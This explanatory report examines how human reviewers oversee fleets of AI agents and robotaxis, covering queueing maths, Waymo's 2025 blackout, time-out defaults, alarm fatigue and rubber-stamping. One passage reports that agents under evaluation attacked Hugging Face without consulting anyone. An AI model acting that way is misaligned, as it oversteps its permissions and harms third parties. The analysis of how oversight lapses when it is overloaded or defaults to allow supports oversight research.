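A high return on human effort doesn't guarantee that every robot gets help in time. A fleet could earn a high total reward while one robot waited indefinitely at the bottom of the list. An agent confidently pursuing a wrong goal would also be near the bottom.

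Fleet-DAgger also treats people as interchangeable, unlike DeCCaF, which came two years later. Each of Fleet-DAgger's simulated robots has its own copy of the environment, so a problem with one robot never causes a problem for another. In a real warehouse or city, the same event can stop many robots at once.

### How long an agent waits for a reviewer

Call centres plan their staffing by calculating waiting times with a standard queueing model called M/M/c, or Erlang C. It assumes that questions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that reviewers take them in order, that answer times vary randomly around an average, and that no agent gives up waiting.

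Let λ be the average number of questions per minute, s the average number of minutes per answer, and c the number of reviewers. The workload is a = λ × s, the average number of reviewers who are busy at once. The average wait is then

A = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

P(wait) = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + A)

average wait = P(wait) × s / (c − a)

In the example fleet, 345 questions in 480 minutes gives λ = 0.719 questions per minute. Each question takes four minutes, so a = 2.875. With four reviewers, A is 10.12 and the other terms in the denominator total 11.97, so a question has a 46% chance of waiting. The average wait, including questions that don't wait, is 0.458 × 4 / 1.125, or 1.6 minutes.

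| Reviewers | Share of time they are busy | Average wait | Questions that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 30 minutes | 67% |
| 4 | 72% | 1.6 minutes | 3% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.4 minutes | 0.1% |

The agent's total response time also includes the four minutes a reviewer takes to read and decide. Two reviewers can answer only 240 of the day's 345 questions, so there is no stable average with two.

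Three reviewers can answer 360 questions a day, 15 more than arrive, but the average wait is half an hour because questions come in clusters. Reviewers sit idle during quiet spells and can't save that time for busy ones. With so little spare capacity, they take hours to clear each cluster.

The table gives steady-state figures, the averages the queue would settle into if the day never ended. The queue reaches them quickly with four or five reviewers, but with three, an eight-hour day that starts with an empty queue is too short to reach them, and the average wait would be roughly 10 to 15 minutes. If the reviewers leave unanswered questions for the next morning, the average wait will move towards 30 minutes.

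These figures depend heavily on how carefully reviewers work. If each answer takes five minutes instead of four, the average wait with four reviewers rises from 1.6 to nearly 10 minutes, and three reviewers can no longer keep up. So a manager who asks reviewers to read more closely may need to hire another one. Otherwise, the growing queue will pressure them to read quickly again.

Adding reviewers also reduces the number of questions each one answers. Three reviewers would get 115 each per day, and five would get 69. On FALCON's example fatigue curve, accuracy falls to 73% by the 60th case in a session, so even five reviewers might be too few to keep answers accurate. The queueing formula doesn't capture this because it doesn't measure answer quality.

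Improving the detector can help more than adding reviewers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar goals instead of 5%, the fleet would send 107 questions a day, which two reviewers could answer with an average wait of about one minute.

Reviewers can also take the most urgent questions first. Suppose one question in ten concerns an action that can't be undone. If three reviewers always take those first, the average wait is about 1.4 minutes for those questions and about 33 minutes for the rest. The overall average is still 30 minutes, so this helps only if most agents can wait.

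Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity because clusters of questions from different agents tend to even out. If the fleet grows to 2,000 agents and asks ten times as many questions, 31 reviewers can keep the average wait to about a minute. Ten separate teams of four would need 40 people and leave agents waiting longer. An operator therefore has good reason to pool its reviewers, as long as the questions are independent.

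### The San Francisco blackout

Agents in a fleet usually run the same software, so an event that makes one ask for human review is likely to make the others ask too. This happened to the robotaxi company Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the cars wait until an assistant has dealt with the request, which usually happens promptly. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

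The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings together give this sequence of events:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
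| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo stops on its way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline and ask the company to move the car |
| 5:55 pm | Staff call again, and Waymo suspends its service at about the same time |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of incidents involving driverless cars than at any other time of the day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One was on the line for 53 minutes.

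Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts reported the number of stops as a number of cars, including one from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, which wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA counted at least 63 times when someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

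The dark traffic lights didn't cause all of these stops. Waymo points out that the total includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers' behaviour, and that some cars retrieved by hand had parked out of the way. The car at the substation blocked traffic more than two hours before the surge in requests, so a backlog probably didn't cause that. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the power cut from those of the stranded cars. Still, it found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

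The cars recognized the situation, and many could handle it without help. They requested confirmation as an extra precaution dating from Waymo's early deployment. This had worked during smaller outages, when few cars requested confirmation at the same time. With hundreds of cars in the area without power, the precaution helped block the streets.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. In his view, Waymo was unable to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having problems. It suspended service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads.

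Bryant Walker Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, suggests another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause delays that keep growing, beyond what a staff shortage alone would produce. Photographs from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In the queueing formula, an answer frees the agent, but a car with permission to go still can't move if the car in front is waiting. Assistants would have to answer the front car first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

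A car that got help at one dark junction might also reach another within a few blocks and ask again. Suppose a car normally needs 30 seconds of an assistant's time every 20 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 40. If it needs the same help every two minutes during a blackout, the fan-out falls to four, and the company needs ten times as many assistants for the same number of cars.

### What Waymo and California have changed

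Waymo told the Commission that it had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. According to SFCTA, Waymo added at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had improved training for its hotline staff and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

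Marking a blackout area is like sharing one answer across a fleet, and it has the same benefits and risks. Every car receives the reason the lights are dark, which may be enough at most junctions, but not whether a particular junction is clear of pedestrians and fire engines. If the original requests for confirmation prevented some accidents, a car that sends fewer of them loses some of that protection. Waymo hasn't shown how often assistants told a car to wait, so it is hard to judge how much protection the requests provided.

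Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. The agents respond to requests and don't watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. In September, King's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026) put the fleet at more than 3,800 cars and still cited 70 agents. If the number of agents hadn't changed, each would have had about 54 cars.

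This ratio doesn't show whether 70 agents are enough, because that also depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often assistants intervene. Waymo also didn't say at the city hearing when it would increase its capacity.

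If all 829 cars in the blackout area had each sent one question at the same moment, 70 free agents could have answered them in about six minutes at 30 seconds per question, or about 24 minutes at two minutes per question. In practice, those agents also serve other cities, and some have other duties, such as handling collisions.

California's new rules mostly cover what happens once a car is in the way. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The department can also limit a company's fleet size. These rules would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but they don't set a deadline for companies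 to answer a query from a car.

The California State Assembly's background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), describes training and licence requirements for remote assistants but mentions no minimum number of assistants per car. It also explains a new duty to report "vehicle immobilizations", including whether several of a company's cars stopped at once. A stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Over 96% of the stops during the blackout wouldn't have counted, because the cars drove on by themselves. A company could therefore have long queues for assistance but report few immobilizations.

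The Public Utilities Commission already collects data on shorter stops, but companies can claim it is confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to release its figures for the blackout, citing trade secrets. Waymo published them three weeks later. Without such figures, a city can't tell whether the remote assistance staff is growing with the fleet.

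Some critics want regulators to require more as fleets grow. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argue that companies above a certain size should have to show they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants them to have backup remote operations. SFMTA asked for emergency plans that match the size of the fleet and for joint exercises to test them.

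When a company has too few people to help its cars, the work may fall to others. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency department, complained at the March hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, Fortune (2026) reported. Waymo agreed that it relied on them too much. They were never part of the company's review team, and moving cars takes time they could spend on emergencies.

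### When the whole example fleet asks at once

Suppose the example fleet's warehouse changes its labels overnight. In the morning, all 200 agents find their goals unfamiliar and ask at the same time. Four reviewers, who would normally keep the average wait below two minutes, now have 50 questions each. At four minutes per question, the last agents get their answers after three hours and 20 minutes, and the average wait is 98 minutes.

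Even this estimate is optimistic, because agents start asking their ordinary questions again as they get their answers and return to work. If those questions join the back of the queue, the queue takes nearly six hours to clear. To answer all 200 original questions within 12 minutes, the operator would need 67 reviewers, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Pooling reviewers speeds up ordinary service, but it slows recovery from a shared problem if the operator cuts the spare capacity that a larger fleet doesn't seem to need. The 31 reviewers who could comfortably handle 2,000 agents on a normal day would take four hours and 18 minutes to answer 2,000 simultaneous questions.

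Since hiring for the worst case is so expensive, an operator has to recognize a burst early. An alert like Waymo's can be simple. The example fleet normally sends 0.72 questions per minute. If its questions arrive independently, an alert set at six or more questions in the same clock minute would sound by chance only about once every 20 working days. It would sound almost immediately if the whole fleet asked at once. A slower problem, such as a new product that spreads through the warehouse over a week, might never trigger it.

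The operator could group the questions by cause. If 200 agents are asking about the same label, reviewers can share one confirmed answer with them in minutes instead of hours. This works only if the same answer suits every agent. An agent carrying glass and one carrying steel may send the same message about a label but need different answers.

Another option is to slow down the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting for approval and the number of approvals per hour. If the workload exceeds the limit, the operator must delay the agents, pause those with low priority, or add reviewers.

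With three reviewers in the example fleet, pausing 20 of the 200 agents lowers the average steady-state wait from 30 minutes to about seven, though the fleet gives up 10% of its work. Pausing helps less during a burst because the questions are already in the queue.

Reid and colleagues also suggest letting an automated policy handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, which would free reviewers for more serious questions. Operators would still need to staff for bursts, since an unfamiliar event may well make many agents propose risky actions at once. Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded oversight can go unnoticed for some time before any specific failure gets through. An operator that counts only completed reviews might even see the count rise as reviewers start to rush.

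Many agents can stop at once for reasons other than a queue for review. According to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026), a system failure stopped around 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan in March 2026. Extra reviewers can't fix that kind of problem unless they can restart or move the cars.

Reviewers can help only if agents ask them questions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents didn't ask a person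 before they acted, so a larger team of reviewers waiting for questions would have made no difference. If all 1,200 had asked, the example fleet's four reviewers would have needed 20 hours to answer them.

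## What the agent does while it waits for an answer

Even a well-staffed review team takes time to answer. With four reviewers, an agent in the example fleet waits 5.6 minutes on average, including the four minutes a reviewer spends on the question. A warehouse robot can usually stand still that long, but a truck in a motorway lane can't. The designer has to decide in advance what the agent does while it waits, and what happens if no answer comes.

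### Where the time goes

Response time is mainly the time the question takes to reach the review team, the time it waits in a queue, and the time a reviewer takes to read it and decide.

For self-driving vehicles, transmission is the best-documented part of the wait. In 2026, seven companies answered questions about remote assistance from US Senator Edward Markey, who had also asked about delays. The figures in this table come from the Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

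| Company | Average one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | not reported |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | not reported |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | not reported |
| Zoox | not reported | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | not reported | not reported |

Waymo describes its figures as medians, so half of its messages may take longer. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these companies' assistants only give advice while the vehicle drives itself, and the office found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for giving advice.

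Transmission is probably a small part of the wait. Waymo told the senator by letter that the average time from a car's request to an assistant's advice is "a matter of seconds". If that means ten seconds, transmission to and from a US centre takes up 3% of the wait. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman writes of "a few tens of seconds", but he was making a legal argument, not reporting a measurement.

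A low average can also include a few very long waits. One wait of 50 minutes among 1,000 requests adds only three seconds to the average. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who spent 50 minutes behind two motionless Waymos and called the police, although the cars may not have been waiting for an answer. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced a bill that would set standards for the delay between vehicle and assistant. If the standards covered only transmission time, a company could meet them and still leave its cars in a long queue for an assistant.

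Published response times are hard to compare because they start at different points. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) measures from when the operator accepts a request, which excludes time spent in the queue. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that before making any decision, the operator checks and confirms the notification, connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation. One expert said that remote driving is profitable only if operators do other work between requests, so they may also have to interrupt another task first.

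In software work, the person may not notice the question. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request. The developer's next message came a median of 1.4 minutes later, but one gap in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. These gaps include breaks and pauses before new tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how fast people answer an agent's questions.

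*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) suggests why some answers take so long. A common guideline is that people lose attention after waiting about ten seconds for a computer, and an agent's run lasts much longer. A person who turns to other work has to keep checking on the agent, because it may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment. If they forget to check, the agent's question stays unread.

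| Setting | Typical times | Part that probably dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each way, seconds in total | Reading and deciding |
| Drone in the FleetScape study | 5 seconds to understand the situation, 33 to steer | Carrying out the help |
| Example fleet, four reviewers | 1.6 minutes in the queue, 4 with the reviewer | Reading and deciding |
| Example fleet, three reviewers | 30 minutes in the queue, 4 with the reviewer | Queueing |
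| Coding agent | Median of 1.4 minutes, sometimes hours | Noticing the question |

A faster connection would make almost no difference in any of these cases.

### Stopping and the minimal risk condition

The agent has four main options while it waits:

| Option | Works well if | Goes wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still does no damage | The agent blocks others, or leaves a job half done |
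| Continue with reversible work | The agent knows what it can undo | A step turns out to be permanent |
| Fall back to a known goal | The agent can get there safely | Getting there takes the judgment it lacks |
| Proceed after a time limit | Delay does more damage than an error | Reviewers are overloaded or absent |

Stopping requires the least judgment, which suits an agent that has just flagged its own judgment as doubtful. It also keeps the situation close to the one the agent described in its question to the reviewer.

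Self-driving vehicles combine stopping with falling back. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain the "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, a standard from the engineering organization SAE. A vehicle that can't operate safely within the conditions it was designed for has to bring itself to a state of minimal risk, typically by slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on its hazard lights.

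Stopping a self-driving car for safety assumes that the car is less dangerous when it isn't moving and that everyone else can get around it. Tandon and colleagues collected incidents where others couldn't easily get around the stopped cars. In Austin in 2026, a self-driving car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way there. During severe weather in 2024, several cars in the same city pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach and couldn't move. Many more got stuck in the city during the 2025 blackout.

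Tandon and colleagues conclude that vehicles need to understand gestures and instructions from police and other people on the scene, and that remote assistants should be able to guide the vehicles out of the way. Their collection doesn't count the stops that prevented a crash, so it can't show how often stopping is the wrong choice. But it does show that a "minimal risk" stop can minimize risk to the vehicle and its passengers while delaying an ambulance behind it.

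Stopping can do damage in software too. A coding agent that stops halfway through converting a database may leave half the records in the old format and half in the new one, so that no program can read them all.

The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe different ways to handle the wait. Motional's vehicles typically come to a safe stop before asking, so a slow answer adds delay but little danger. Aurora says that if no assistant responds, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars keep making their own driving decisions after they send a request, and resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers. This avoids delays, but an answer that arrives after the car has decided can't prevent a mistake.

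The Office of Senator Markey objects that pulling over when contact is lost works only if the vehicle can reach a safe place without help. Two of the companies have partly prepared for cases where it can't. As a last resort, Tesla's assistants can take direct control at no more than 10 miles per hour to move a badly placed car. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

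### Carrying on with work that can be undone

An agent that keeps working while it waits needs to know which actions it can undo. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained simulated robots to recognize irreversible states, which the robots can't recover from on their own. For example, a robot arm that has pushed a peg off the table can't pick it up again.

Their method, PAINT, works as follows:

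1. A classifier estimates whether the robot could still recover from its current state. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot asks for help.
2. The robot may take a fixed number of further steps before help arrives.
3. A person resets the scene and labels the states since the last reset as reversible or irreversible.
4. The robot retrains its classifier on the labels. It also learns to avoid irreversible states, because each one earns less than the worst ordinary reward.

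Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first irreversible state in a recording without labeling every state. They label the middle state, then repeat the process on the earlier half if that state is irreversible, or on the later half if it is reversible. For a recording of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels.

The robots needed 80 resets to learn a task with a mug and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one every 25,000 steps, according to Xie and colleagues. If each step took five seconds, a robot would request a reset about once every 35 hours, and a six-minute wait would hardly matter. The requests also became rarer as training went on.

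PAINT asks for help once the robot seems to be stuck, when the peg may already be on the floor. This is acceptable in a simulator because a reset repairs everything. In one maze task, the robot learned faster when it moved at random once it concluded it was stuck, because it saw more kinds of irreversible states. A real robot that did this might do more damage while it waited.

The classifier also learns from states a person has labelled, and an unfamiliar goal may lead to states unlike any of them. In the maze, it marked everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the robot could have left. This error was harmless, and even useful, because the robot had no reason to go there. The opposite error would let an agent carry on with an action it couldn't undo. Some actions are reversible only in a narrow sense. For example, an agent can delete a file it has shared,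 but not the copies other people have made.

The agent still needs the reviewer's answer, but it loses less time to each question if it works on a different task while it waits. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can do this while they wait for a slow software tool. The agent has to keep track of several tasks and recognize which steps depend on the missing response. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) extends this parallel work to updates from users.

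When the answer arrives, the agent has to fit it into the work it has done since asking. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tested this by giving language models a maths problem or a question about an image, then sending a missing detail or correction after they had started reasoning. The models could use the late information without extra training, but the later it arrived, the less accurate they were. Accuracy fell faster on the image questions because the correction sometimes arrived after the model had answered.

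On a road, the situation may change before the answer arrives. The companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles check advice against current conditions and reject anything unsafe. His office doubts this, because federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. It is unclear whether a delay contributed to the error.

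### When nobody answers

If a question has a time limit, the designer also has to choose what happens when it expires. The agent either doesn't take the action (a default of "deny") or goes ahead as if a reviewer had approved it (a default of "allow").

The cost rule from earlier can help with this choice. In the example fleet, 86% of flags are false alarms, so acting on a flagged goal has an expected loss of about 14, using the earlier loss of 100 per error. If a needless refusal causes a loss of 5, denying has an expected loss of 0.86 × 5 = 4.3. Denying is better as long as more than about 5% of flags are real. But if every stop causes a loss of 20, as it might for a car in a traffic lane, allowing becomes the better default.

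The default also changes how much it matters whether a human answers in time. In the first calculation for the example fleet, denying permission to agents that got no answer in time would have cut harmful actions from about 21 a day to about 15.

A time limit that defaults to "allow" can let most agents go ahead without review when many ask at once, even if few do on an ordinary day. Suppose agents in the example fleet go ahead if no reviewer has started on their question within ten minutes. In the same queueing model as before, with expired questions leaving the queue, fewer than 1% of questions expire on an ordinary day with four reviewers, and about 8% with three. But on the morning when the warehouse changes its labels and all 200 agents ask at once, four reviewers can start on only 12 questions in the first ten minutes, so the other 188 agents go ahead, all with the same unfamiliar labels.

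With a default of "deny", the same morning would halt the warehouse, but the operator would notice immediately. With a default of "allow", a problem is harder to notice because the agents keep working and the queue stays short, so the operator needs to record expired questions separately from approved ones.

### Why operators are tempted to switch the questions off

An agent that normally acts every five seconds misses 72 actions when it waits six minutes for an answer. Agents in the example fleet ask 345 questions a day and wait an average of 5.6 minutes for each answer, which takes up about 32 of their 1,600 working hours. An operator might accept losing 2% of the work, although 86% of that loss comes from false alarms.

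Waiting for an answer delays much more work at night. An agent that asks at 1 a.m., when the reviewers start at 9 a.m., misses 5,760 actions. Suppose the example fleet works an eight-hour night shift without reviewers, and each agent stops at its first question. By morning, about 82% of the agents will have stopped, and the fleet will have done less than half of its work. The reviewers will arrive to about 164 questions, which will take four of them two hours and 44 minutes to answer.

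Many businesses can wait a few minutes for an agent to respond. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that limits on response time were most often set in minutes, and that only five of 20 detailed case studies needed responses in real time. But some of the deployed agents process requests in overnight batches, when there may be nobody to answer a question.

Coding agents have the same problem even if they rarely ask. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. If a turn takes as long as an average request in the TraceLab recordings, 100 turns take about seven hours and include three questions. If each answer comes after the median gap of 1.4 minutes, the three answers add about four minutes. But if one question comes up at 1 a.m. and goes unanswered for eight hours, the job takes more than twice as long.

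The operator sees these delays every morning, but a question that prevented harm may look no different from one that wasted time. If the operator switches the questions off, output rises immediately, while the harm may not appear for months. A default of "allow" at night has much the same effect, even though the agents still ask.

A company can instead keep reviewers on duty at all hours. Aurora assigns its assistants to 12-hour day and night shifts, while Waymo spreads its staff across the United States and the Philippines. A small company with a few agents may not be able to afford a night shift for a handful of questions.

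The operator could also let the agents ask all their questions before the staff go home. But the HiL-Bench results suggested that many questions come up only once the work has begun.

A third possibility is to make agents wait only before actions they can't undo. If one question in ten concerns such an action, about 16% of the example fleet would have stopped by morning, and the fleet would do about 92% of its night's work. People could review the other questions the next day, but by then the agents would already have taken any actions they wrongly classified as reversible.

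## Keeping reviewers attentive when most alarms are false

Even a timely answer is worthless if the reviewer approved the action without reading the request. In the example fleet, six out of seven flags are false alarms, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right 86% of the time. When alarms are frequent and mostly false, people pay less attention to them, which is called alarm fatigue. It can lead to rubber-stamping, or approving actions without examining them.

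### Why attention falls

Every false alarm lowers what a reviewer can expect to gain from examining the next flag. The example fleet's reviewers spend four minutes on each question, or about 29 minutes for every unfamiliar goal they see. If real flags are spread randomly, more than a fifth of runs of ten flags contain no real ones. A reviewer who starts to skim after such a run usually gets away with it, which makes skimming more tempting the next time.

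Attention also fades over a long session, even if the work doesn't change. Psychologists call this a loss of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in their experiments come and go, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An agent's question also stays on the screen, so a reviewer won't miss it by looking away for a moment. But fatigue can still affect performance when the image stays put. The radiologists whose fatigue curve was used to test FALCON found fewer cancers as they read more mammograms.

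### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, whether or not they are tired. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up on the empty pictures much sooner when tools were rare.

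In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes how he later repeated the test with X-ray images of luggage. Observers looked for the same 20 guns and knives among either 40 or 1,000 bags, and missed about twice as many in the larger set.

Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in people who had just qualified to screen bags. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested experienced radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, the team slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the daily workload of a Boston hospital. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session.

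| Search | Missed when half of the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered pictures | 7% | 30% (1% had a target) |
| Guns and knives in luggage | about 20% | about 40% (2%) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% | 30% (about 1%) |

Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in their daily work were found by all six readers in the later session. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, try harder when they think the patients are real.

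The effect is even stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compares this to mammography, where about one scan in 100 shows cancer but any particular sign of it may be ten times rarer. Unfamiliar goals probably follow the same pattern, since they make up 1% of the example fleet's goals but a reviewer may see any one kind only once.

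The size of the effect depends on what share of the cases sent to the reviewer are real problems. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. The example fleet is just above that 10% threshold, since 14% of its flags are real. A coding agent that asks permission for every command is probably far below it, because almost all of its commands are harmless.

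Reading a command is different from searching a picture, so these percentages may not carry over to agents. Some misses may also be slips. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who rarely see a target can get into the habit of pressing the "nothing here" button too quickly. A reviewer with the same habit might notice the danger just after approving a command, and a short delay before it runs would let them withdraw the approval.

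### Alarms in hospitals and security centres

Hospitals have struggled with alarm fatigue for years. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The urban and academic hospitals averaged one every 30 seconds, and the rural hospital one every two minutes. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one.

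Staff responded more slowly when alarms were more frequent, especially to low-severity alarms. The median response time rose by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour when the alarm was low-severity, and for every 128 when it was high-severity. By that estimate, going from the rural hospital's alarm rate to the urban hospital's would add about 19 seconds to the response time for a low-severity alarm and less than one second for a high-severity one.

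This suggests that people can stay attentive to the most urgent alarms when a machine labels them reliably. An agent that flags an unfamiliar goal may not be able to label its alarms this way, because it may not know what is at stake. The study measured how quickly staff confirmed alarms, which doesn't show whether they then responded correctly.

Estimates of how many alarms are false vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which intensive care patients had 950 to 987 alarms a day, of which 71% were valid and 15% false, and another study in which only 17% of alarms correctly identified a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. Differences in definition may explain part of the gap, since a monitor can correctly detect a drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds and needs no response. An agent's flag can likewise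 be correct but useless if the goal is new but harmless.

Computer security teams face the same problem. *Cutting the Fuse (2025)* cites an estimate that a typical company gets over 17,000 alerts a week, more than 51% of them false, and mentions other estimates of 60 to 80%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers (2026)*, a survey of the field, cites one large organization where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, a team that spends one minute on each alert works about 167 hours for every alert linked to a real attack.

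The survey also counts alerts that never receive a decision. This is useful because an overloaded team may keep its accuracy high on the alerts it examines by ignoring the rest.

People who receive too many false alarms often turn the alarms off. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a study of hospitals in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, found that nurses in units with frequent false alarms often disabled alarms and lost confidence in the ones that remained.

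There is less evidence about remedies for alarm fatigue than about the problem itself. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study by Bi and colleagues, which found that training nurses in alarm management, including how to adjust alarms to each patient, reduced both alarm fatigue and false alarms. But another study found that nurses often left the default settings in place. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of research published from 2021 to 2025, found only nine studies that met its criteria. The designs it lists include quality improvement projects, quasi-experiments, surveys and interviews, but no randomized trials. The hospital research therefore gives good reasons to reduce false alarms, but little reliable evidence about how much each remedy would help.

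### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The most direct evidence about reviewers of AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic wanted to know whether people who answer these prompts notice when a command is dangerous.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

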